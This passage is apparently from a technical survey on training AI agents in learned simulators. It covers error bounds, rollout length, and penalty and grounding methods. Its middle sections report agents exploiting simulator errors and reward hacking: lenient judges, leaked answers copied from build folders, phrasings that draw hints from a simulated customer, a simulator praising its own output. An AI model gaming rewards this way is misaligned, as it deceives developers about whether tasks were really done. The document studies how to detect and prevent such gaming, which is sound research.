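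The simplified space also omits hidden state. Two checkout pages can look the same when one account holds $60 and the other $10, and the theorem would treat them as one state. Chen and colleagues state that both errors can be very small in practice, but they tested the simulator using GPT-4o's ratings on a scale from 0 to 2, which can't be converted into either error. They may be right that agents can learn from an imperfect simulator, but the evidence for this comes from their agents' success in real environments rather than from the theorem.

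### When the policy changes, so does the average error

The lemma also has a version that uses the average error over the states a policy visits in the simulator, as in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023). A mistake on a page that the agent almost never opens adds little to this average. The average is closer to what developers measure, but it holds only for that policy.

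A simulator's average error can rise during training even if the simulator doesn't change, because the agent can learn to repeat actions that the simulator handles wrongly. Suppose an agent submits an order without an address on one step in a thousand, and the simulator wrongly accepts it. This mistake adds 0.1 percentage points to the average error. If RL rewards the action until the agent takes it on one step in ten, the mistake adds 10 points. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make this point about a model that is 99% accurate on average but fails on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

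Random errors in the reward are easier to tolerate than consistent ones. Timor and colleagues showed that in REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, reward errors that average out to zero make learning noisier without biasing it. More rollouts reduce the noise. But if a judge consistently overrates orders without an address, the agent learns that mistake more reliably with more rollouts.

### MBPO: many short rollouts from real states

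One way to limit compounding error is to keep imagined rollouts short and start them from recorded real states, as SimPLe does. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which uses rollouts of k steps. Rollouts from different points in a 30-step purchase can together cover the whole task, so no single rollout has to stay accurate for 30 steps.

The paper gives a lower bound on the real return. After combining two of its terms, it reads:

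$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{branched}} - 2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that made the recordings, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the simulator's average error under the new policy. Longer rollouts reduce the penalty from $\varepsilon_\pi$, because the training data depends less on where the old policy went, but they increase the penalty from $\varepsilon_m$, because the simulator has more steps on which to make errors.

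By this formula, another imagined step is worth taking while $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$ exceeds $\varepsilon_m$. With a discount of 0.95 and a policy change of 10%, the best length is 14 steps if the simulator's error is 5%, and 5 steps if it is 8%. If the error is 10% or more, the best length is zero. These lengths are only a guide, because the total penalty for 14 steps is 67, which is more than the largest possible return of 20.

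Developers usually know the simulator's error only for the old policy. Janner and colleagues' bound for that case assumes the worst about the new policy, so the best rollout length is always zero, which means not using the simulator. They therefore measured how the error grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the simulator had learned from more data, which gave them a reason to use short rollouts.

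MBPO worked much better than its guarantees suggest. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance of SAC, the algorithm it builds on, after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, giving SAC about as many updates without imagined data did not produce the same gain. The best schedule on Hopper lengthened the imagined rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

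Short rollouts suit DynaWeb less well, because it has no critic like SAC's to estimate the reward after the cut-off. Ding and colleagues still got their best results with imagined rollouts of four or five steps, because the simulator's invented details built up in longer ones. But in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a study of robot policies, longer rollouts gave better results throughout the tested range. The suggested explanation is that more of them succeeded and so earned a reward. The best length therefore depends on both the simulator's accuracy and how far away the reward is.

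### Errors that change nothing

The bounds treat every wrong prediction as a possible disaster, but an agent needs the simulator only to tell good actions from bad ones. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. A simulator with rewards $\tilde r$ and transitions $\tilde p$ is "value equivalent" to the real environment if, in every state s:

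$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tilde p}\,v(s')\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\,v(s')\Big]$$

The equation must hold for every policy π and every value function v in a chosen set. Each side is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the same quantity Q-learning uses as its target.

Suppose the real shop randomly shows one of two confirmation pages that differ only in layout, and the simulator always shows the first. If the layouts count as separate states, the transition error is 0.5 and the transition part of DreamGym's penalty is 760. But the error is harmless because both pages are worth the same to the agent. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the picture badly but can still be perfect for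 training.

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on which policies and value functions are considered. As that set grows, fewer simulators qualify, until only a perfect one does. A simulated shop that accepts orders without an address is good enough for policies that always fill one in, but an agent in RL also tries other policies. New tasks can require the simulator to get more details right.

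Training a simulator for accuracy doesn't necessarily produce the most useful one. Grimm and colleagues proved that when a network is too limited to model everything, training it to fit the data as closely as possible can miss a value-equivalent model that the same network could represent. The network may use its capacity to model irrelevant noise instead.

### Better predictions, worse policies

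Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called this conflict between accuracy and usefulness "objective mismatch". They trained 1,000 models of a simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and used each to plan the cart's movements. Accuracy across all possible situations had no clear relation to the reward. They then adjusted the last layer of one model, about 1% of its weights, to reduce the reward without lowering the model's accuracy on recorded data. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy rose slightly.

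That experiment deliberately looked for a harmful change, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually happens. *DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the mismatch to improve a simulator. The method updates a robot policy with GRPO on imagined video, runs the updated policy in the target environment, and then adjusts the video model so that training on its video leads to better results there. Its average success rate was 13.1 percentage points higher than that of WMPO, an earlier method that trains the video model on pixel accuracy, although the new model's pixel error was 17% higher. The target environments were conventional robot simulators, and each adjustment needed 30 extra rollouts in them, which would be a serious drawback on a live website.

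*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tested language agents that learn to predict their environment. Some trained on observations that didn't match their actions, which made their predictions much less accurate, but they still did substantially better on tasks than untrained agents. So some of the benefit of this training must come from something other than accurate knowledge of the environment. Accuracy can still matter for a separate simulator, because its responses determine which actions earn a reward.

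### Choosing an error budget

Suppose a developer wants the simulated and real success rates on a 30-step task to differ by no more than 5 percentage points. If any single error could make the task fail, the simulator can be wrong on at most about 0.17% of steps. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, the developer would have to check about 1,750 randomly chosen predictions and find no errors. This accuracy is sufficient but not necessary, since agents have learned useful skills from simulators that were wrong far more often. The check applies only to the policy that produced the sample, so the developer would need to repeat it as training changes the policy.

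The effect of simulator error on training depends on which predictions are wrong, so no theorem gives the highest error rate at which training still works. A developer can learn more by sorting the errors by whether they change the reward or the best action, and checking the ones that do first.

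## How do agents exploit a simulator's mistakes?

An agent exploits a simulator when it earns reward by doing something that works only because the simulator is wrong. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because RL makes high-scoring rollouts more likely whatever the reason for the score. The best-documented case is an agent that learned to play Doom in 2018. For language-model agents, some evidence comes from simulated users and simulated test results, but very little from simulated websites.

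### A shortcut that doesn't exist

In the three-page Dyna example, the correct click on Home was worth 0.81. Suppose the model wrongly records that clicking a banner on Home leads straight to Done, with a reward of 1, when the real banner leads to a page about an expired offer.

| Choice on Home | Value in the model | Value in the real shop |
|---|---|---|
| The right click | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The banner | 1 | 0 |

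The agent chooses the banner. In Sutton's full loop, it would soon click the banner for real, and its estimate for the banner would drop to 0. An agent that practises only in the simulator never makes that real click, and further practice strengthens its preference for the banner.

Underestimating how well an action works does less harm. If the banner were a real shortcut that the model left out, the agent would still buy the kettle in three clicks. The agent learns to favour actions that the model overestimates and avoid those it underestimates, so the errors that shape the finished policy are mostly overestimates.

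Agents exploit a simulator's mistakes even if it is right on average. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.65 on average. With 1,000 such actions, it will be about 0.82, so a wider search finds larger overestimates. This applies only to errors that are the same on every attempt.

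*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_{\text{real}}(\pi') > J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

Here J is the expected return, π could be the policy that clicks the banner, and π′ the one that makes the three right clicks. A simulator that overrated every policy by the same amount would not be exploitable, because it would still rank them correctly. The paper proves that on large sets of policies, nearly every imperfect simulator reverses at least one such pair. The exceptions are simulators that rank all policies exactly as the real environment does or score them all the same. But the proof shows only that a reversed pair exists, so the difference between the two policies may be tiny, and training may never find them.

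### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for a short scenario in Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across the room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score of 750 counts as solving the scenario.

The simulator was built from 10,000 recorded games of random play. An encoder compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The policy had only 1,088 weights. An evolutionary algorithm, which tries many sets of weights and builds on the best, trained the policy entirely inside the recurrent network.

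In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. No movement has this effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually reaches situations unlike those in the recordings, and the network's predictions there are wrong.

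Their agent also received the network's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. A web agent that reads only the simulated pages doesn't have this access, so this kind of trick may be harder for it to discover.

The network predicts several possible next frames, each with a probability, and picks one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. The usual formula is:

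$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a monster fires in 1% of steps at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it fires about once in 9,800 steps, which is longer than any game, and at 0.1 it practically never fires. At 1.15 it fires in 1.8% of steps. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
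|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |
| Best earlier agent on a public leaderboard | – | 820 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost the whole simulated game but did slightly worse than random play in the real one. A developer who chose an agent by its simulated score would have picked the worst of the five.

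The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation than the result at 0.10, because whether they vanished depended on how the agent moved. At 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent had no fireballs to learn from and was not quite exploiting a mistake.

More randomness helps with both problems. Fireballs appear, and a movement that extinguishes a fireball in one rollout may fail in the next, so the policy can't rely on it. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was also harder than the real one, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the simulation was too difficult to learn much from, although the agent's real scores varied far less from game to game. The simulated scores alone were not enough to identify the best temperature.

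### A customer who is too predictable

To train a customer-service agent, a developer may have to simulate both the company's software and the customer. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used real code and a real database for the software, but had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play the customer. A program checked the final state of the database. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent twice, once with the customer model's temperature at 0.1 and once at 1.0.

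The agent with the more predictable customer earned more reward in training, and earned it sooner. The team then tested both agents on τ²-bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the first agent's scores stayed high throughout. With GPT-4.1, its score on the retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent, trained at a temperature of 1.0, had scores with GPT-4.1 that held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first.

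Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores fit this explanation but don't prove it, since an agent could also become too used to one simulated customer's way of writing without getting extra help. GPT-4.1 is a simulated customer too, so the test doesn't show how the agent would do with people. Li and colleagues report in their survey that agents' success dropped sharply when a model trained on 384,000 real conversations replaced a prompted GPT-4o as the user. Prompted models seem to be unusually cooperative customers, which agents can exploit.

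### Wrong transitions, lenient judges and leaked answers

A wrong transition lets the agent skip something the real software requires. *Gecko* (2026) describes an earlier tool simulator that answers every call, including invalid ones a real server would reject. In robotics, *WoVR* (2026) reports that long rollouts in a video model can end in false successes, and that RL then trains the policy towards outcomes that exist only in the video. Outsiders can also mislead a simulator on purpose, as Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) show in *False Prophets*.

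A lenient judge rewards an agent for a task it didn't complete, even if every simulated page was correct. In *SWE-World*, where a language model predicts whether a bug fix would pass its tests, Sun and colleagues compared a judge that gave its verdict immediately with one that reasoned first. With the immediate judge, the agent's attempts collapsed to a very short length during RL, which they interpret as reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task). With the reasoning judge, the reward rose steadily and the attempts became only a little shorter. In a separate comparison, reasoning raised a judge's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

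Even the judge from the stable run made many mistakes. It was right in 75.4% of cases, 77.9% of the fixes it passed were correct, and it passed 77.0% of the correct fixes. These figures imply that it also passed about 27% of the wrong ones. If the judge is equally reliable on hard bugs, a larger share of the rewards for those bugs is false, and they are where the agent has the most to learn. On a bug that the agent fixes in only 5% of attempts, about 87% of the rewards would go to wrong fixes.

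Models that judge conversations can be exploited in a similar way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model in conversations with a simulated user, while a second model scored the replies. The scores kept rising, but results on a separate test, MindEval, improved at first and then declined. The trained model had learned habits such as asking several questions at once. The simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* also learned to exploit its judge, by praising its own output.

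A leaked answer lets the agent succeed without solving the problem. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that agents in an early training run copied the finished code from places such as build folders and package caches. They did so in 12.33% of all attempts at a group of programming tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. An attempt that copied the code was therefore about five times as likely to earn a positive reward as one that didn't.

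Those agents worked with real files, but a simulator can also leak answers. The *SWE-World* simulator, for example, has access to the correct fix. Suppose the kettle shop's software charges customers twice. A real test reports only that the total is $50 when it should be $25. A simulator with access to the fix might invent an error message that names the faulty line, and the agent could learn to run tests just to get such hints.

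*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes false passes caused by gaps in the tests from those an agent gets by actively using leaked information. The distinction matters when a developer repairs the environment, but less during training, because the training algorithm reinforces both.

### How a silent error rewards an unfinished order

A simulator can give exactly the right response while getting the state behind it wrong, which happened often in the *EnvSimBench* tests by Liu and colleagues. An agent can exploit such a hidden error without doing anything that looks strange.

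Suppose the real shop shows "Order received" after a click on "Place order", but holds the order until the customer approves the payment on another page. The simulated shop shows the same message but doesn't track the payment. A judge that sees only the transcript finds an order for the right kettle and gives a reward of 1.

Suppose four of a group of eight attempts stop at this message, and all four get the reward. The other four go on to the payment page, where three finish the purchase and get the reward, and one makes a typing error and gets 0. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each rewarded attempt has an advantage of about +0.38 and the failed one about −2.65. The average advantage is therefore about +0.38 for the attempts that stopped early and −0.38 for those that went on to pay. GRPO trains the agent to leave orders unpaid, because going on to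 the payment page in the simulator can lower its reward but never raise it.

This example is an inference from how GRPO works, since *EnvSimBench* did not train agents in the simulators it tested.

### Little direct evidence from websites

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, provide an unusually direct comparison for websites. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to fill in forms in a version of WebWorld, with a language model as the judge. They also tested it on the same 150 tasks in a real browser, where a program checked the submitted form. The table shows the agent before training and after three rounds of practice, as percentages of attempts:

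| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the simulator, according to the judge | 74.9 | 79.3 |
| Success in the browser, according to the program | 25.6 | 44.4 |
| Success only in the simulator | 51.8 | 36.4 |

The simulator had many faults that the agent could exploit. It accepted badly formed actions that the browser rejected, and it could show values that the agent had never entered. The judge could also accept wrong calculations. But the agent relied on these faults less after training. The share of its simulated successes with no matching success in the browser fell from 69% to 46%, though some of these mismatches are due to chance, because the agent attempted each task separately in the two environments. The share of browser attempts with an invalid action also fell, from 29% to 15%.

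So a simulator can give many false rewards while the agent still improves at the real task. There seems to be no published case of a web agent that kept improving on a simulated site while getting worse on the real one. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists agents exploiting a simulator's blind spots as an open challenge, but the main reason to expect this to become a serious problem for web agents is older RL results such as the Doom experiment.

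Web agents may be less prone to exploiting a simulator's mistakes, because a language model already has a good idea of how people shop, while the Doom policy was trained from scratch. But the experiments may also have been too short to show a decline. With the simulated customer, the decline began only after 600 to 700 training steps. Simia trained its agent in the simulated office for 64 steps, and the Qwen team compared simulated and live search over 60.

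### Catching exploitation during training

The most reliable check is to test the agent periodically in the real environment during training. If the simulated reward keeps rising while real success falls, the agent is probably exploiting the simulator, and the developer can go back to an earlier version of the agent. Hashmi and colleagues tested their form-filling agent in the browser after each round of practice. However, small tests detect only large declines. With 100 independent attempts per test and a success rate near 50%, two tests can differ by 14 percentage points by chance alone.

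When real tests are too expensive or too risky, a developer can test the agent in a second simulator that was not used in training. *LOGIGEN* used GPT-4.1 for this. The test works only if the two simulators make different mistakes. Two language models may both wrongly let a shop accept an order without a phone number, and an agent that exploits this mistake would pass the test.

Developers can also read rollouts, starting with those that earned the most reward. In the *Maco-RL* run, a random sample of ten rollouts would have contained no copied code about 27% of the time, compared with 0.4% for ten drawn from those with a positive reward. Sudden changes in length are another warning sign, as with the very short rollouts in *SWE-World*. But the unpaid order looks normal in a rollout, so to find that error, someone has to know how the real shop handles payment or repeat the same clicks there.

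*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested whether its agents' language model could predict the simulator's preferences. The agents wrote plans for acting under a set of rules, and a simulator determined what each plan achieved. The researchers collected 441 pairs of plans, each with one that had scored and one that had not, and asked the model which the scoring system would prefer. It couldn't tell reliably, which they count as evidence that the agents had not simply learned the simulator's preferences. The test is weaker than it looks, because an agent can benefit from a simulator's errors without being able to predict its verdicts. The Doom policy, which had only 1,088 weights, benefited from such errors but could not have answered the question.

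## What keeps an agent from exploiting the simulator?

No known method rules out exploitation, but several make it less likely. Pessimistic methods lower the reward or value of simulated outcomes when the simulator's predictions are uncertain, while grounding ties training to real data. Researchers developed most pessimistic methods on simulated robots, and few seem to have tried them in language-model simulators. Teams that train web agents have relied mainly on grounding.

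### Five simulators instead of one

A single simulator's output doesn't show which predictions are guesses. In the banner example, the simulator predicted that clicking an expired offer would complete a purchase worth 1, while the correct route was worth 0.81. If a developer trains several simulators on the same recordings, their predictions should match on pages that the recordings cover well and differ on other pages.

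*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to simulated robots. Its method, PETS, trains five neural networks, each on its own random sample of the recorded steps. The samples are drawn with replacement, so each network sees about 63% of the distinct steps, some more than once.

Each network predicts a range of possible next states, which lets PETS separate two kinds of uncertainty. A shop may show one of two adverts at random, and more recordings won't make the choice predictable. A simulator may also be unsure whether the shop accepts two coupons on one order, but a single recording could settle that. The range that a network predicts reflects randomness, while disagreement between networks reflects missing knowledge. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), measures disagreement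 as:

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat f_m(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat f_m$ is the prediction of network m, M is the number of networks and μ is their average prediction.

PETS uses the networks to plan, simulating 20 futures for each possible sequence of actions and choosing the sequence with the highest average reward, without subtracting anything for disagreement. Averaging alone gives some protection. If one of five simulators wrongly links the banner to a finished purchase, the banner's average reward is 0.2. If four do, it is 0.8, still just below the right route. The banner comes out ahead only if all five simulators share the mistake.

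PETS matched SAC's final performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with an eighth as many real steps, and PPO's with 1/125 as many. Of the several kinds of model Chua and colleagues compared, groups of networks that each predicted a range did best on three of four tasks, and a single network that made one fixed prediction did worst.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Pessimism matters most in offline RL, where the agent learns only from recordings and a simulator, because no real steps expose the simulator's errors. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, added a penalty to MBPO, the algorithm that uses short rollouts from recorded states:

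$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

The simulator predicts the reward $\hat r$, u is its uncertainty about the step, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose λ is 2, the uncertainty about the banner is 0.4, and the total uncertainty along the right route is 0.02:

| Choice on Home | Value in the simulator | Penalty | Value after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right click | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
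| The banner | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The agent now takes the correct route, as it would with any λ above 0.5. But it would also avoid the banner if the banner were a real shortcut missing from the recordings.

The method comes with a guarantee. If u is never smaller than the simulator's true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return can't exceed its real return. Writing J for the real return, Yu and colleagues prove that the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies:

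$$J(\hat\pi) \ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\ \big\{J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi)\big\}$$

Here $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total uncertainty along the simulated rollouts of policy π, with later steps discounted. The simulator should be accurate for the policy that made the recordings, so the new policy should do at least about as well as that one. The guarantee requires u to cover the true error everywhere, including on pages that nobody has recorded. If the simulators all assign low uncertainty to their predictions about the banner, u is close to 0 and doesn't cover the error, so the guarantee no longer holds.

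In practice, MOPO sets u to the widest spread that any of its networks predicts, rather than to the disagreement between them. Chua and colleagues had already warned that these predicted spreads can take arbitrary values far from the training data, where the penalty matters most. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has no theoretical guarantee.

MOPO still worked fairly well on 12 sets of robot recordings from a benchmark called D4RL, where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. It averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, which lacks the penalty, and did better on 11 of the 12 sets. On the remaining set, which included expert recordings of the one-legged robot Hopper, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, while an agent that simply copied the recordings scored 111.9.

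The penalty made the greatest difference on a task that was not in the recordings. The recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the agent had to make it run at a 30-degree angle. MBPO earned a return of 14, while MOPO earned 2,531, more than the 2,312 of the best recorded attempt.

Robotics researchers still use this penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with PPO to train policies for real robots. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that a policy without the penalty earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty lowered the imagined reward but brought it closer to the reward in the test environment.

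*WIMLE* (2026) instead gives uncertain steps less weight in training. This keeps more of the simulated data, but a false reward with a small weight still pushes the agent in the wrong direction, though more slowly.

### Ending the rollout or making the simulator hostile

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It trains four networks and compares every pair of predictions. If any two differ by more than a threshold, the simulator moves to a state called HALT, where the agent stays and gets a low reward at every step. In the shop, a click on the banner would end the session with a loss. MOPO lets an agent pass through one uncertain page if the later rewards are high enough, but MOReL doesn't let it continue past that page.

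MOReL had the best average result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and recordings. Kidambi and colleagues also trained an agent in the same kind of simulator without HALT. That agent did well at first, but on three of the four robots its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. With HALT, the agent's real performance improved fairly steadily, and its return in the simulator never rose far above its real return.

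If an agent stays close to the recordings, its performance depends on their quality. With the four-legged robot, MOReL's agent scored 3,663 when the recordings came from a half-trained policy and 1,001 when they came from a random one.

Two later methods don't need to measure uncertainty. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reported that uncertainty estimates were inaccurate in some situations and led to poor results. Its method trains the critic on both real and simulated steps, and lowers the critic's values for simulated actions that the recordings don't support. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) trains the simulator to make predictions that reduce the agent's return while still fitting the recordings. Since no recording shows a click on the banner, this simulator could learn to predict that the click leads nowhere.

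None of these designs is clearly the best. In a later comparison on 12 sets of recordings, MOPO averaged 70.3, RAMBO 67.7 and COMBO 66.8. MOPO's average is higher here because the comparison used a later version of the benchmark. EDAC, a pessimistic algorithm that uses no simulator, averaged 76.0.

### When a perfect simulator made the agent fail

That comparison comes from Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who dispute the usual explanation of why penalties work. They replaced the learned simulator with the robot's true dynamics and left the rest of the training unchanged. If simulator errors were the main problem, the agents should have improved. Many collapsed instead. The table shows some of the scores for MOBILE, the best of the penalty methods, and for RAVL, the team's own method:

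| Robot, with recordings from a half-trained policy | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, perfect simulator | RAVL, perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

They trace the collapse to short rollouts. Suppose the recordings show only the shop's home page, and imagined rollouts last two clicks. The agent reaches Results after one click and Product after two, and then the rollout ends. The critic uses its estimate for Product to update its estimate for Results, but the agent never clicks anything on Product, so nothing corrects the Product estimate. Suppose that estimate starts at 5, even though no purchase is worth more than 1. With a discount of 0.9, the estimate for Results rises to 4.5 and the one for Home to 4.05. The agent then heads for Product because of an untested estimate, even though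 every simulated page is correct.

Sims and colleagues call such states "edge-of-reach". In a simple test environment with perfect dynamics, the agent learned successfully when they supplied correct values for only these states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training. On one of the robot tasks, the imagined rewards would have had to be around 100 million for simulator errors to explain how large the critic's estimates grew, but they stayed below 10.

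Uncertainty penalties hide this problem because simulators tend to be less certain about states far from the recordings, and edge-of-reach states are usually far from them too. A perfect simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears. RAVL instead trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate, which discourages the agent from seeking states whose value it has never tested.

So the robot benchmarks don't show as clearly as they seemed to that penalties stop agents from exploiting wrong predictions. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned simulators are already very accurate on these benchmarks, and that elsewhere wrong predictions and the edge-of-reach problem may occur together. Websites are probably such a case, but the edge-of-reach problem doesn't arise for the many web agents that train without a critic, on rollouts that earn nothing unless they reach the end of the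 task. These agents get false rewards from wrong pages and lenient judges, the kind of errors that penalties were originally meant to address.

### Why uncertainty is harder to measure in text

A robot's state is a list of numbers, so the distance between two predictions measures how much they differ. For text, difference in wording can be a poor measure. "Order confirmed" and "Thank you for your purchase" share no words but report the same outcome, while "Order confirmed" and "Order not confirmed" differ by one word and report opposite outcomes.

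If a penalty adds up the uncertainty of each token, random details can outweigh the outcomes that matter. An eight-digit random order number carries about 27 bits of uncertainty, while whether the order goes through carries at most one. The penalty would lower the score of every successful purchase because of its order number, and would barely reflect the risk that the real shop would refuse the order. A developer could instead compare consequences, such as whether the order went through, what the balance is now, or what a fixed agent would do next.

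Several language models may also agree on the same mistake. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) describes a robot simulator whose five predictors share part of their network, and treats it as established that this makes their disagreement look too small. Five simulators fine-tuned from one language model share far more, including everything the model learned in pretraining about how shops usually work. Using models from different companies may not prevent shared mistakes. In the *EnvSimBench* tests, three general-purpose models wrongly rejected the same valid wildlife sightings for the same reason.

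Running one simulator several times is simpler than training several, but it doesn't reveal errors that the simulator makes every time. If it always predicts that a shop will accept orders without an address, the runs will agree even when the real shop requires one. Training separate simulators takes far more computation. The one in DynaWeb has about 120 billion parameters, and training five of that size would take about five times as much computation as training one.

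GRPO can also cancel the penalty. Suppose one of eight attempts exploits the simulator for a reward of 1, and a penalty of 0.8 reduces that to 0.2. If three attempts succeed without the exploit and get 0.96 each, and four fail with 0, the exploit's advantage is about −0.4, and training discourages it. But if the other seven attempts all fail with 0, the exploit's advantage is about +2.6, the same as without the penalty. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so only the order and relative spacing of the rewards matter. On a hard task, the penalty has to push the exploit's reward below that of an attempt that fails without exploiting the simulator, as MOReL's HALT state does.

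There seems to be little published work on such penalties for training agents in language-model simulators. The survey by Li and colleagues describes two systems that use confidence when the agent chooses an action. In WAC, a judge rates its confidence in each simulated action, and the agent proposes new ones if every rating is too low. FOREAGENT predicts which of two machine-learning programs will do better and, if it is confident enough, runs only that one. Neither system changes the reward during training. The survey treats "hallucination drift", in which the agent reaches states that its simulator never learned about, as an open problem for simulators that write free-form text.

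### Mixing in real rollouts

In DynaWeb's main experiments, half of the training rollouts were real expert ones. When Ding and colleagues varied this share, about 40% was enough for agents to do much better than with fine-tuning alone, and raising it further helped little.

Simulated rollouts worked best at four to five steps. Shorter ones often ended before the agent could complete the task, and the paper's error analysis helps explain why longer ones also did worse. When an action changed only part of a page, the simulator's description of the change matched the correct one 97% of the time. But about 36% of actions led to a substantially different page, and GPT-5 judged roughly 12% of the predictions for those actions to be completely wrong, or about 4% of all steps. If such errors are independent, about 20% of five-step rollouts and 36% of ten-step rollouts contain at least one completely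 wrong page.

Ding and colleagues interpret the real rollouts as correcting the simulator's biases. They could have separated this effect from imitation of the expert by replacing the expert rollouts with the agent's own attempts on the real site.

Adding expert rollouts to a group doesn't lower the reward for an exploit. Suppose a group contains four expert purchases and four simulated attempts, two of which earn a reward by leaving the address blank while the other two fail. Six of the eight rewards are 1, so every rewarded rollout, including the two exploits, gets an advantage of about +0.6. The agent therefore learns to leave the address blank as well as to imitate the expert.

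### Correcting the simulator with real failures

Other forms of grounding change the simulator's predictions. DreamGym, for example, retrieves recordings from a replay buffer. A recording of the shop refusing an order without an address could prevent the false purchase, but only if the buffer contains one and the search finds it.

A written rule can apply more widely than a single recording. Li and colleagues describe WorldMind, which compares its predictions with what really happens and stores rules drawn from the failures, such as needing to hold a knife before slicing. In the shop, one refused order could lead to the rule that every order needs an address. But that rule would cause a new error if the shop sells gift cards that need no address.

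WebEvolver retrains its simulator as the agent's behaviour changes, but it keeps only successful real attempts. If the agent leaves the address blank on a real site and the order fails, the simulator isn't trained on that attempt, even though it needs such failures to correct an exploit. The survey also lists DynaWeb as retraining its simulator alongside the agent, but Ding and colleagues describe training the simulator beforehand on recordings.

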